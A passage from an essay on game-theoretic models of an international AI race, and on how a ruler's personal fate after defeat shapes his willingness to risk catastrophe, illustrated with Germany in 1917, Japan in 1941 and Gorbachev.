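Suppose finishing first is worth 1, finishing second is worth 0.2, and a careful country has only a 10% chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating against a careful rival then raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 90%. The extra 40 percentage points are worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If c is below 0.32, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier game in which both rulers rushed.

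If c is above 0.32, a country prefers to be careful as long as its rival is careful, but it still accelerates if its rival does. Game theorists call this a coordination game. It is stable for both countries to be careful or for both to accelerate, so each country's choice depends largely on what it expects the other to do. The cost c doesn't affect the choice of a country whose rival is already accelerating, because the country will suffer that cost either way. This assumes that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if the second country added to the danger.

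They also let the countries choose again each round, earning returns from ordinary AI, until one develops AGI. Suppose that accelerating would bring a net gain of 0.2 if AGI arrived in the current round. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint can hold as long as a careful country earns about 0.02 more per round from ordinary AI than it would by accelerating. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be 0.2. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain if both sides believe the race is nearly over, which is also when the country that is behind would be most frightened.

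Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are reasons not to race. If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, rivals would have grounds to attack the project before it was finished. If it could defeat a great power's armed forces, it would be as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they add that the rapid improvement needed for such a military advantage would make control harder to keep. Even if its makers kept control, whoever ran it would gain enormous power at home, which could destroy the democracy the project was supposed to protect.

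"The Manhattan Trap" concludes that rational states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer that neither raced and would race only if it expected the other to. This is the same coordination game, with a different explanation of why racing is so harmful.

The argument works less well for a dictator. Concentrated power threatens a democracy, but a dictator might welcome it as long as he is the one who holds it. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states put survival first, but a state can survive a settlement that its ruler doesn't. They note that a state might tolerate its rival's project, rather than attack it, if it thought it could win the race itself. So a frontrunner that pulls well ahead may discourage the laggard from racing but give him more reason to bomb its data centres, because he no longer has any hope of winning.

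### When the laggard races alone

The countries in the RAND model start in equal positions, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* gives one side a head start. Each side can race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that side wins, and pausing carries none. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C, where W is the winner's advantage and C is the cost of losing control.

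A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, converts the frontrunner's lead into a chance of winning. If both sides make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the capability gap and σ is the amount of uncertainty. A lower σ makes the race more decisive. With Δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, P is about 88%. Racing against a side that pauses is worth an extra 0.15 of capability. If only the laggard races, the effective gap falls to 0.05 and the frontrunner's chance of winning falls to 62%.

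| | Frontrunner wins | Laggard wins | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Only the laggard races | 62% | 38% | 5.7% |
| Only the frontrunner races | 97% | 3% | 14.6% |
| Both race | 88% | 12% | 15% |

"Pause" is a slightly misleading name for the careful option, because a side that pauses hasn't stopped and can still finish first. In the model, someone always wins. The paper describes σ as covering doubts about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the equations σ only determines how much luck affects who gets there first.

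Comparing the payoffs gives the value of C above which a side prefers to pause. If its rival is pausing, this threshold is

C = [W / (1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × p − 1.

If its rival is racing, the threshold is

C = [sW / (1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × p − 1.

Here s is the safety level of a side that races, 0.85, and p is the rival's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. B is (1 − s)/σ, or 1.5. If the winner takes everything, so that W = 1, the four thresholds are:

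| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner pauses when C is above | −0.38 | 1.35 |
| Laggard pauses when C is above | 3.56 | 16.4 |

C can't be negative, so the frontrunner always pauses if the laggard does. When C is below 1.35, both sides race, which the paper calls "Preemption". When C is above 3.56, both pause, which it calls "Safe Harmony". Between these values, the frontrunner pauses even though it expects the laggard to race, and the laggard races alone, which the paper calls "Subversion".

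The frontrunner pauses because doing so still leaves it a 62% chance of winning and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 5.7%. The laggard has much more to gain from racing, which raises its chance of a safe victory from 12% to 32% but brings a 5.7% chance of catastrophe.

The fourth situation, "Trust", arises when the sides are closer together. If they are exactly level, each side will pause if its rival pauses once C is above about 1.6, but it won't pause if its rival races until C reaches about 8.9. Between these values, each side pauses only if it expects the other to pause. With these settings, once the gap exceeds about 0.13, the laggard races alone at some values of C. A bigger lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause, and the laggard takes advantage of this.

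The thresholds are easier to interpret as values of L. When W = 1, L is C/(1 + C), so only the laggard races when L is between about 0.57 and 0.78. He may therefore think that defeat is three-quarters of the way from extinction to victory and still take the risk. In this range, he takes the risk because he is behind, even if neither side is fanatical and both have the same preferences.

This result depends on how large a shortcut the laggard can take. If racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, with a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, he races alone when C is between about 0.5 and 5.9. At 20% the range shrinks to between 2.0 and 2.8, and at 30% it disappears, because the laggard would gain so much ground that the frontrunner would no longer pause while he raced. The prediction is therefore strongest for modest shortcuts, which are probably also the easiest for a ruler to justify to himself.

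### A ruler who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W and a catastrophe is worth −C. The paper caps W at 1, so a safe defeat is never worth less than 0 and is always better than a catastrophe with a positive cost. This cap excludes a ruler who considers defeat as bad as extinction. Raising W to 1 + C would include him, because a safe defeat would then be worth −C, the same as a catastrophe. The paper doesn't cover this case, so what follows extends its model.

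With W = 1 + C, the ruler pauses beside a pausing rival if

1 + C ≥ (1 + C) × [1 − exp(−B)] / (1 − s) × p.

Both sides contain 1 + C, which cancels and leaves

p ≤ (1 − s) / [1 − exp(−B)] = 0.15 / 0.777 ≈ 0.19.

So he pauses only if his rival's base chance of winning is below about 19%. How bad a catastrophe would be no longer affects his decision.

With a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner's rival has a 12% chance of finishing first, so a frontrunner with these preferences still pauses if the laggard does. He pauses to protect his own chance of a safe victory, not to save humanity. Racing would increase his chance of finishing first from 88% to 97%, but 15% of those wins would end in catastrophe, so his chance of a safe victory would fall to about 83%. The laggard's rival has an 88% chance, far above the limit for pausing. No laggard can meet that condition, because a frontrunner's base chance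 is always at least 50%. Against a racing rival, the limit falls to about 5%, below the 12% that the frontrunner faces. If both rulers think this way, both therefore race, and the chance of catastrophe is 15%.

In this model L equals (1 − W + C)/(1 + C). When W = 1 + C, L is 0 and r* is 1, as in the single-ruler case. This is consistent with the frontrunner's willingness to pause, because pausing leaves him an 88% chance of victory, whereas conceding would leave him none. If he could avoid the risk only by conceding, he would race in this model too.

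### Does a shared catastrophe cancel out?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy first, even for players who consider catastrophe far worse than losing. Suppose the winner of a race gets a prize worth 100, pays 10 to deploy its AI and has an 85% chance of deploying it safely. Otherwise everyone suffers a loss of 1,000. Deploying first has an expected value of 85 − 150 − 10 = −75. Letting the rival deploy is worth −150, because the country gets no prize and still bears the same risk. Deploying first is better by 75. If the loss is 10,000 instead, the two values become −1,425 and −1,500, and the difference is still 75.

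With a loss of 1,000, a country in this position would deploy first for any prize above about 12, although deploying has a positive expected value only above about 188. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the loss is 10,000, the range extends to almost 1,800. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter anyone, and makes it more likely that the race has a negative expected value for everyone in it.

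The algebra is right, but it assumes that someone will deploy now and that both sides' systems are equally dangerous. If the rival would also hold back, waiting is worth 0, which is better than −75, so the country should wait. A larger catastrophe would give it even more reason to wait. Tan accepts this for a nuclear standoff, where a side that doesn't strike can expect to survive. He thinks AI is different because his model starts once the race is under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. The RAND model starts earlier, when both sides can still hold back.

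The cancellation also fails if one side's system is more dangerous. Suppose a laggard's rushed system has a 70% chance of being safe and the frontrunner's has an 85% chance. With a loss of 1,000, deploying first is worth 70 − 300 − 10 = −240 to the laggard and waiting is worth −150, so he should wait. If the loss were only 100, he should deploy. The size of the loss matters again because his choice changes the chance of a catastrophe.

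Tan's own extension covers differences in safety, but he concentrates on players who think their system is the safer one. For them, a larger catastrophe is an extra reason to hurry, because they believe they are saving the world from a careless rival. Under the same equation, it is a reason to slow down for a ruler who knows that his shortcuts make his system less safe. The prediction for a ruler who is behind therefore depends largely on whether he admits this to himself.

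In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a laggard comes close to Tan's case when the frontrunner is racing. The laggard can then reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 14.6% by pausing, so he wouldn't pause until C reached 16.4. But if the frontrunner is pausing, the laggard raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 5.7% by racing. A frontrunner that wants fear of extinction to restrain the laggard therefore has to be careful itself.

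Tan's cancellation and the case of W = 1 + C have different causes and need different remedies. In Tan's model, a ruler may dread extinction but believe he can't prevent it, so he might change his mind if his rival were careful. When W = 1 + C, the ruler considers defeat as bad as extinction, so he wouldn't care whether his restraint made the world safer and would need better terms for the loser instead.

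Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because it would only make both sides raise their estimates of the harm a disaster would do. That follows if the rival will deploy regardless. But a disaster could still change a laggard's decision if it persuaded the frontrunner to wait, or proved that rushed systems fail more often than careful ones. Tan's warning about monitoring is more convincing. Inspections may calm a race while both sides are far from finishing, but a laggard who can see that his rival is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. This danger is greatest when the laggard is only a little behind, because he needs a system that could plausibly win.

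### What changes when a person makes the decision

Most of these models let each side choose only once. In a real race, the frontrunner would probably notice the laggard catching up and could change its mind. Suppose C is 2 in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*. With a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races alone. If the laggard's sprint then shrinks the gap to 0.1, the frontrunner does better by abandoning its caution and racing too. The laggard might hold back if he foresaw this, or he might hope to finish before the frontrunner reacted. The RAND model has repeated rounds, but its countries remain evenly matched throughout.

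Most of these models also assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so a laggard who races and loses does no harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption in one version, where both sides run risky tests during the race. Each side then takes fewer precautions, because its rival gets some of the benefit.

The models mostly assume that both sides agree about how dangerous the technology is. Tan's extension is a partial exception, and Emery-Xu and colleagues let states hide their capabilities but not their views of the danger. Disagreement could greatly affect whether a laggard races. In the example with a gap of 0.2 and a pausing frontrunner, a laggard who accepts that racing carries a 15% risk will pause if his L is above 0.78. If his advisers have persuaded him that the risk is only 2%, and racing is just as fast, he will pause only if his L is above 0.97, so he would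 race even if he thought defeat was almost as good as victory.

The payoffs in these models also belong to states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* acknowledges that politicians play games within each country too, such as an American party trying to keep power through a four-year election cycle. In a personalist regime, the ruler's private payoff may be the only one that matters. Suppose a country would get through defeat fairly well, with an L of 0.85, while its ruler expects to lose his office and perhaps his freedom, and has an L of 0.3. If the rival pauses, the country is better off pausing too, but the ruler is better off racing. A model that used the country's payoffs would wrongly predict a pause if the ruler made the decision.

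## What defeat costs a ruler personally

How far a ruler's L falls below his country's depends on how likely defeat is to remove him and what happens to him afterwards. Nobody has yet lost a race to build superintelligence, so the evidence comes from rulers who were losing wars or empires.

### Gambling for resurrection

The manager of a secretly insolvent bank has a reason to put the remaining deposits into very risky loans. If the loans pay off, the bank survives and he keeps his job. If they don't, the bank fails, as it would have anyway, and the depositors bear the extra loss. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, which means taking a risk that is bad on average because only an unlikely success would save the person taking it.

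Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, apply the idea to leaders who send troops abroad. Such leaders know much more about the intervention than the public does, which makes it hard for the public to control them. Voters might sensibly throw out any president who loses a war, because this discourages presidents from starting foolish ones, but it also gives a president who is already losing a reason to keep fighting.

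Suppose a ruler is losing a border war. If he settles now, his country loses a province, which we can count as 10. If he fights on, he has a 20% chance of recovering the province and an 80% chance that his army collapses and the country loses 50. The country loses 0.8 × 50 = 40 on average if he fights on, so it should settle.

Now suppose that the ruler's generals will shoot him if he loses even one province. Keeping his office is worth 1 to him, and a settlement and a collapse are both worth 0. With a 20% chance of success, fighting on is worth 0.2, so he fights on, and he would do so even if the chance were 2%. If the generals would instead let him retire after a small loss, and he values retirement at 0.3, he should settle. The threat of being shot after a collapse then restrains him, because he can avoid it by accepting the smaller loss.

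In an AI race, the corresponding ruler is one for whom conceding (L) and failing (D) are worth the same. If both mean execution and he cares only about himself, the highest extinction risk he would accept (r*) is 1, as in the race model with W = 1 + C. Suppose instead that both mean prison, which he values at 0.1. With a 20% chance of winning and a perfectly safe rival, his bid is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 before we count the risk of extinction, so his r* is 1 − 0.1/0.28, or about 64%. If conceding would bring the retirement worth 0.3 while failing still meant prison, he shouldn't bid even with no risk of extinction.

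### Why a leader's appetite for risk changes

Downs and Rocke's explanation relies on the public knowing less than the leader. In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) get a similar result when nobody has private information. The leader in their model cares only about staying in office. He stays if he has the support of at least half of the "selectorate", the people whose support decides who rules, such as voters, party officials or army officers. Each member is more likely to support him if the conflict turns out better.

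On a scale where 0 is total defeat and 1 is total victory, let x be the outcome and also the probability that any one member supports the leader. With n members, his chance of survival is approximately

u(x) = Φ[√n × (x − 1/2)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the number in brackets into a probability. The curve is S-shaped. It is almost flat near total defeat, steep around the halfway point, and almost flat again near total victory.

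With a selectorate of 200 people, a leader heading for a mediocre defeat at x = 0.4 has about an 8% chance of survival. A strategy with an even chance of raising the outcome to 0.6 or lowering it to 0.2 would keep the average at 0.4 but raise his chance of survival to about 46%, because 0.6 would probably save him and he had little chance of surviving at 0.4 anyway. A leader who is winning at 0.6 already has a 92% chance of survival. An even gamble between 0.4 and 0.8 would reduce it to about 54%, so he should avoid it. Two leaders with identical characters could therefore differ in how reckless they are because they are on different parts of the curve.

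The winning side could offer concessions to keep the losing leader from gambling. According to Goemans and Fey, whether it does depends on which leader's career is more sensitive to the outcome. If the winning leader would also be in danger after a bad result, she makes a generous offer and they settle. If the losing leader needs a good result much more than she does, the concession that would satisfy him is worse for her than the risk of his gamble, so she lets him gamble. They fail to settle even though neither has misjudged the other. The obstacle is a commitment problem between the losing leader and his own supporters, who would be better off promising to forgive a modest defeat but would have no reason to keep that promise afterward.

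Goemans and Fey give losing office a value of 0 whether the leader retires peacefully or dies in prison, though they acknowledge that a total defeat could bring a much worse fate than a moderate one. If we applied their model literally to a gamble on extinction, the end of humanity would be no worse for the leader than losing office. To predict what a leader would do, we need to know what happens to leaders who lose office.

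### What happens to leaders who fall

In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) compares democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, and distinguishes three fates for a leader after a war: staying in power, losing power, and losing power and also being exiled, imprisoned or killed. He finds that only leaders of mixed regimes are likely to suffer the third fate even after a moderate defeat. An elected leader who loses a war usually loses office without further punishment. A dictator can often use his police to stay in power after a modest defeat. A mixed regime represses its opponents enough to make them want revenge but not enough to control them. Goemans develops the argument in his book *War and Punishment*, which uses the First World War as its main case.

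The most repressive ruler is not necessarily the most desperate, as an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose keeping office is worth 1, and L is the average of what the ruler gets if he stays and what he gets if he falls.

| After a modest defeat | Chance of keeping office | Value of life after falling | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leader | 10% | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Leader of a mixed regime | 20% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
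| Secure dictator | 70% | 0.05 | 0.72 |

After a defeat, an elected leader will probably lose power but won't suffer much, while a dictator will probably keep power but would suffer terribly if he lost it. The leader of a mixed regime risks both losing power and suffering terribly for it, and has by far the lowest L.

In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) finds that the way leaders leave office significantly affects their later fate. He distinguishes between leaving through ill health, by regular procedure, and by irregular removal, such as a coup. A ruler who fears a coup therefore has more to lose than one who fears a vote, even if both are equally likely to be out of office next year.

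Much of this research draws on Archigos, a dataset by Goemans, Kristian Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza that records how national leaders since 1875 gained and lost office and what happened to them soon after. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Chiozza and Goemans used such data to argue that leaders who risk removal by force are more likely to start conflicts, while those who risk only a regular removal are less likely to. This seriously qualifies the idea of gambling for resurrection, because it suggests that insecure leaders gamble only if they also expect something worse than retirement.

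*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and finds that personalist dictatorships are especially likely to end violently. A personalist ruler and the relatives he has put in charge of the police have more reason to hold on until they are forced out because, unlike a party or an army, they usually can't survive the fall of a government and negotiate about their future.

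Alexandre Debs and Goemans argue in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010) that a leader is more willing to make concessions when the outcome of a dispute has less effect on whether he stays in office, and when losing office is less dangerous. On this account, elected leaders find it easier to compromise than most autocrats do.

Jessica Weeks's *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) finds that personalist and military rulers start more conflicts than civilian party leaderships, which behave much like democracies. It also finds that personalist rulers are more likely to survive a defeat, because they have removed the people who could punish them for it. If so, they may start wars because they have little to fear personally from losing. That is nearly the opposite of gambling for resurrection, in which rulers take risks because they expect to be punished for defeat.

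The two explanations have different implications for an AI race. If a personalist ruler fights because defeat would kill him, he has a low L and is dangerous when he falls behind. If he fights because he can survive defeat, he has a high L and little reason to risk extinction to avoid losing, although he may still blunder into danger because nobody dares to contradict him. Weeks's evidence on who starts wars therefore doesn't show which rulers would risk extinction.

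Part of the disagreement is probably about different stages of a ruler's downfall, since personalist rulers may seldom fall after a defeat but suffer badly when they do. The data also have a selection problem. A ruler who expects to be killed if he loses a war will try hard to avoid one he might lose, so the rulers who do lose wars may be unusually secure or unusually bad at predicting how wars will end. Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders*, conclude only that political institutions strongly affect how much conflict harms a leader, and that war doesn't necessarily leave him personally worse off.

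### Germany's submarines, 1917

By the end of 1916, Germany was slowly losing the First World War. Its leaders had concluded in November 1914 that they couldn't defeat Britain, France and Russia together, and the failed attack on Verdun in 1916 had left them without a plausible plan for doing so. General Erich Ludendorff later wrote that defeat seemed inevitable if the war lasted. An Austrian diplomat, summarising the German reasoning, reported that Germany and its allies could not expect to fight successfully beyond 1917.

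Germany's leaders considered unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning, including American ones. The naval staff calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would make Britain seek peace within five months. But the sinkings would probably bring the United States into the war. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had long opposed the plan as an all-or-nothing gamble with Germany's existence as a great power.

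Goemans and Fey collect evidence suggesting that the others understood the danger too. Germany's ambassador in Washington warned repeatedly that America would fight. On January 8, 1917, after meeting Ludendorff and the head of the naval staff, Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg noted, "We count upon war with America." Bethmann Hollweg asked where Germany would be if the admirals were wrong. The admirals replied that without the submarines, Germany would be exhausted and begging for peace in the autumn. The Kaiser and his advisers approved the campaign the next day.

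The alternative was a disappointing peace. In December, the British prime minister David Lloyd George had demanded that Germany restore what it had taken, pay full reparations and give guarantees, by which he chiefly meant removing its military caste. Germany's rulers were unlikely to accept their own removal, but even a milder peace frightened them. They had asked workers to make enormous sacrifices and refused to share power, so they needed land and money from the defeated enemy to reward the workers instead. Many generals and industrialists thought a peace that brought only higher taxes would end the monarchy.

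Britain's leaders had another way to reward their workers. During the war they prepared a reform that more than doubled the electorate, so their careers depended less on the terms of peace. They also expected to win. The cabinet learned on December 28 that Germany would probably resume unrestricted submarine warfare, but Britain still didn't offer terms that might have prevented it. In Goemans and Fey's model, a confident winner makes this choice when conceding enough to satisfy the loser would leave it worse off than letting the loser gamble.

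The submarines exceeded the navy's target in the spring of 1917, but Britain kept fighting and soon began protecting its ships with convoys. The United States declared war in April and had sent about two million soldiers to Europe by the end of the war. Germany asked for an armistice in the autumn of 1918, and a revolution overthrew the monarchy.

The rulers did much better than they had feared. Wilhelm II lived in a Dutch country house until 1941. Ludendorff fled to Sweden, came home within months and later sat in parliament. Voters elected Hindenburg president in 1925. If Germany's leaders gambled because they expected a disappointing peace to destroy them, they greatly underestimated how good their lives would be after a total defeat, and they may have underestimated L as well.

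The case fits gambling for resurrection well, though Goemans and Fey chose it for its importance and don't claim that it is typical. They also consider two rival explanations. Germany probably wasn't trying to signal its resolve, because it had tried similar campaigns in 1915 and 1916 and backed down under American pressure. Fear that the Allies would break a peace treaty doesn't explain much either, since Germany was willing to restore Belgium on conditions, even though doing so would have made a future invasion harder to resist.

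Overconfidence is harder to rule out. The admirals promised to weaken Britain before America could intervene, and nobody in these discussions put a probability on success. We therefore can't tell whether the campaign was a bad bet on average, or whether its supporters thought it was a good one. Some of the gloomiest statements also come from memoirs that Ludendorff and Bethmann Hollweg published after the defeat, when both had reason to argue that they had no choice.

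### Japan's decision for war, 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and had lost well over 100,000 soldiers there. When it moved troops into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze its assets and cut off its oil. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from America and had enough in storage for less than two years of war, so every month of waiting made its fleet less able to fight.

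Japan's commanders didn't expect an easy victory. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told Emperor Hirohito in July 1941 that he wasn't sure Japan could win at all. The United States produced more than ten times as much steel as Japan. Japan's leaders hoped to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, fortify the Pacific islands, and wait until the Americans grew tired of fighting and negotiated.

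The alternative was to withdraw from China in return for oil. This would have left Japan independent, with its emperor, its navy and its colonies in Korea and Taiwan. Hideki Tojo, then war minister, argued that withdrawal would throw away everything soldiers had died for. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe, who wanted to keep negotiating, resigned in October, and Tojo replaced him.

Concession was also physically dangerous. Naval officers had murdered a prime minister in 1932, and army rebels had killed two former prime ministers in 1936. Hirohito claimed after the war that he would have faced a coup if he had vetoed the attack. He had reason to say so, because the Allies were deciding whether to prosecute him, but the earlier murders make the claim believable.

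About three million Japanese people died in the wars that ended in 1945. The Allies hanged Tojo, Konoe poisoned himself to avoid arrest, and Hirohito kept his throne until he died in 1989.

Goemans and Fey suggest that their mechanism might explain Pearl Harbor, but they give the case only a paragraph and don't trace the decision. They contrast their suggestion with Scott Sagan's view that the United States provoked Japan unintentionally, so the war resulted from miscalculation. The case supports a weaker conclusion than Germany does. Japan's leaders clearly preferred a war they had little chance of winning to a humiliating settlement. It is less clear that they did so to stay in office, since prime ministers changed often and officers' loyalty to the army or navy seems to have mattered at least as much. The leaders also treated withdrawal as an unbearable loss, which fits Kahneman and Tversky's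 experiments, in which people gambled to avoid a certain loss.

The oil embargo was meant to restrain Japan, but it also gave Japan's leaders a reason to attack before their oil ran out. A ruler who is behind in an AI race could face similar time pressure. If tighter chip controls will reduce his chance of winning from 30% this year to 5% next year, he has a reason to gamble now, even if he fears defeat no more than before.

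### Gorbachev and Soviet decline

When Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, the economy was growing slowly, military spending took an enormous share of it, and Soviet troops were stuck in Afghanistan. The United States was also far ahead in computing, which made technology a particular worry. Gorbachev clearly thought the existing system couldn't compete for much longer, though nobody knows what odds he gave the Soviet Union of surviving.

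Gorbachev could have used force within the Soviet sphere with little fear of invasion, because he had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Earlier Soviet leaders had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and he had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany alone. Instead, he announced a cut of 500,000 troops in December 1988, let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989, and accepted a united Germany in NATO in 1990.

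Mikhail Gorbachev lost almost everything a ruler can lose politically. Hardliners tried to overthrow him in August 1991, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed in December to dissolve the Soviet Union, and he resigned on December 25. He then received a pension, a country house and bodyguards. He ran a foundation and died in 2022 at 91.

Gorbachev is an encouraging example of a ler with a huge arsenal who accepted decline, but his case is an imperfect test. For most of his time in power, he thought reform would save both his job and a better form of socialism. Reform was in that sense his gamble, and he wasn't choosing between losing office and gambling to keep it. By December 1991, when he knew he was losing office, he may no longer have been able to rely on the army. He also didn't consistently oppose force, since Soviet troops killed civilians in Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius while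 he was in charge.

Soviet precedent may have made Gorbachev less inclined to fight for power. After the party leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, two years after he had backed down over missiles in Cuba, it gave him a pension and a house. Gorbachev could therefore expect to survive if his colleagues removed him. Nicolae Ceaușescu, who ran Romania with his wife and relatives, had no such precedent. He ordered his forces to fire on protesters in December 1989, and a firing squad shot him and his wife on Christmas Day. The two men also differed in character, so the comparison doesn't prove that their regimes explain their choices. It does fit the argument that a ruler's expected fate affects how hard he fights.

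Wars are an uncertain guide to whether a ruler would risk extinction, partly because the personal stakes differ. When Germany and Japan gambled, millions of other people were in more danger than the men who made the decision. Ludendorff was able to escape to Sweden after Germany lost. A failed gamble on extinction would kill the ruler, his children and everyone who might have sheltered him. None of these cases involved a leader knowingly risking human extinction to avoid defeat, and the comparison is closest for a ruler who already expects to die if he loses.

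### Is "authoritarian" the right variable?

Defeat means different things to a dictator with a loyal police force, a politburo member and a general in a shaky junta, although all three are authoritarian. That label is less useful than knowing whether defeat would remove the leader from power, what would happen to him next, and whether anyone else could refuse to carry out his gamble.

A personalist ruler has few safe ways to leave office, and his ministers owe him their jobs. They may have reason to resist a gamble that risks extinction, since they would die too, but an engineer or general who objects alone takes a large personal risk. However, a modest defeat may not remove the ruler from power, so he can concede as long as he feels secure.

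A party leadership usually has more ways to survive a defeat. It can retire the leader, blame him for falling behind and keep its privileges. But his colleagues have less reason to restrain him if they all expect to lose power with him. Argentina's military junta, for example, seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, days after large protests against its rule. Britain recaptured the islands in June, the army removed the junta's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, and the regime gave up power the following year. Having several men in charge clearly didn't guarantee caution, though the protests can't fully explain the invasion, because the junta had begun planning it before they took place.

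Elected leaders can gamble as well. In Downs and Rocke's argument, leaders are tempted to gamble because their constituents can punish them. In Goemans and Fey's formula, a larger selectorate strengthens that temptation. With only 20 members, a leader heading for an outcome of 0.4 has a 33% chance of staying in power, and an even gamble between outcomes of 0.2 and 0.6 raises it only to 38%. With 200 members, the same gamble raises it from 8% to 46%. A large selectorate is more predictable than a small one, so a leader who is slightly short of what he needs can be almost certain to fall. Goemans and Fey expect larger selectorates to make leaders more reckless when they are losing and more cautious when they are winning, but they leave a comparison of regimes to later work.

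An elected leader might take a foolish military risk to save his career, but he would have to value that career very highly to accept a large chance of human extinction, which would kill him too. Britain's prime minister, Anthony Eden, for example, was under pressure at home in 1956 to stand up to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, who had nationalised the Suez Canal. Eden secretly agreed with France and Israel to attack Egypt, had to stop when the United States objected, and resigned within weeks. He lived for another 20 years and became an earl.

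A corrupt elected leader who expects prison after losing office may have a lower L than a party official in a dictatorship. So may an elected leader who thinks his opponents will never hold another fair election. If a leader like this runs the leading country in an AI race, and believes he would lose office if it lost the lead, that country may be more dangerous than one would expect from comparing constitutions.

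### Would a rival's lead in AI remove him?

Falling behind in technology is much easier to hide or explain away than losing a war, in which soldiers don't come home and foreign troops may occupy the capital. The Soviet Union lost the race to put a man on the Moon in 1969, and its officials spent the next two decades denying that it had been racing. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader at the time, stayed in power until he died in 1982. North Korea's ruling family has kept power while South Korea became many times richer, even though that gap is easy to see without technical knowledge.

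An ordinary American lead in AI, even a large one, probably wouldn't topple Xi Jinping by itself. His party could keep its police and censors, and might use copied or imported AI to improve them. A ruler in this position has a high L, even if his speeches stress the importance of winning.

A decisive strategic advantage would be different, because the winner could choose whether the ruler stayed in power. The winner could disable his weapons, bribe or expose his officials, or give his opponents systems that his police couldn't match. It could also leave him alone if he obeyed. We can't predict which it would do from the data on wars, since no past winner has had that much power over another nuclear state. A ruler's L would depend largely on what he believed about the winner's intentions. Germany's experience in 1917 suggests that frightened leaders can be badly wrong about their prospects.

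A ruler may also stay in office for some time after losing the race, in which case his L depends on his age. Suppose a year in office is worth 1 to him and a year in prison is worth 0.1. If defeat would send him to prison immediately, his L is 0.1 whether he has ten years left to live or thirty-five, because he would spend in prison all the years that extinction would take away. Now suppose the winner would take eight years to remove him. A ruler with ten years left would spend eight in office and two in prison, so his L would be (8 + 0.2)/10 = 0.82. A ruler with thirty-five years left would spend eight in office and twenty-seven in prison, so his L would be (8 + 2.7)/35, or about 0.31.

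By this reckoning, old rulers have less reason to gamble than young ones, because they can hope to die in office before defeat reaches them. Xi turned 73 in 2026. But an old ruler who wants history to remember him as the leader who won may be impatient, and one who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing may not expect to die soon.

Succession can also make concession easier, because a new ruler who inherits a losing race can blame his predecessor for it. Research on wars supports this. PoliSciData's *Leader Change Ends Wars More Often in Autocracies Than Democracies* summarises work by Alejandro Quiroz Flores, who tested whether changes of leader help to end wars between states or merely happen around the same time. He found that the effect varies sharply with the political system. Gorbachev found it easier to bring the troops home from Afghanistan because he hadn't sent them there.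 A personalist ruler who has prevented anyone from becoming his obvious successor has taken this option away from his country, though he has also made himself harder to replace.

A safe place of exile raises L directly. Idi Amin lived in Saudi Arabia for more than two decades after losing Uganda, and Bashar al-Assad flew to Moscow when his government in Syria collapsed in December 2024. But exile has become less dependable for rulers responsible for atrocities. Charles Taylor left Liberia for Nigeria in 2003, and three years later he was facing an international court, which sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Daniel Krcmaric finds in *The Justice Dilemma* (2020) that since the late 1990s, such rulers have become less likely to go into exile and more likely to keep fighting.

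Exile depends on a host whom the winner can't or won't coerce, as Assad had in Russia. If superintelligence gave a rival lasting dominance over every other country, a fallen ruler would have no independent host, and his safety would depend on the winner's guarantees.

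## Whether ideological extremists want humanity to survive

A promise of safe exile may tempt a ruler who mainly wants to stay alive, but it is less likely to tempt one who cares more about a cause than about himself. Hitler's aides urged him to leave Berlin in April 1945 while he still could, but he stayed and shot himself. Someone willing to die for a cause is often willing to let millions of others die for it too. That doesn't mean they would accept human extinction, which would leave nobody to carry on the cause.

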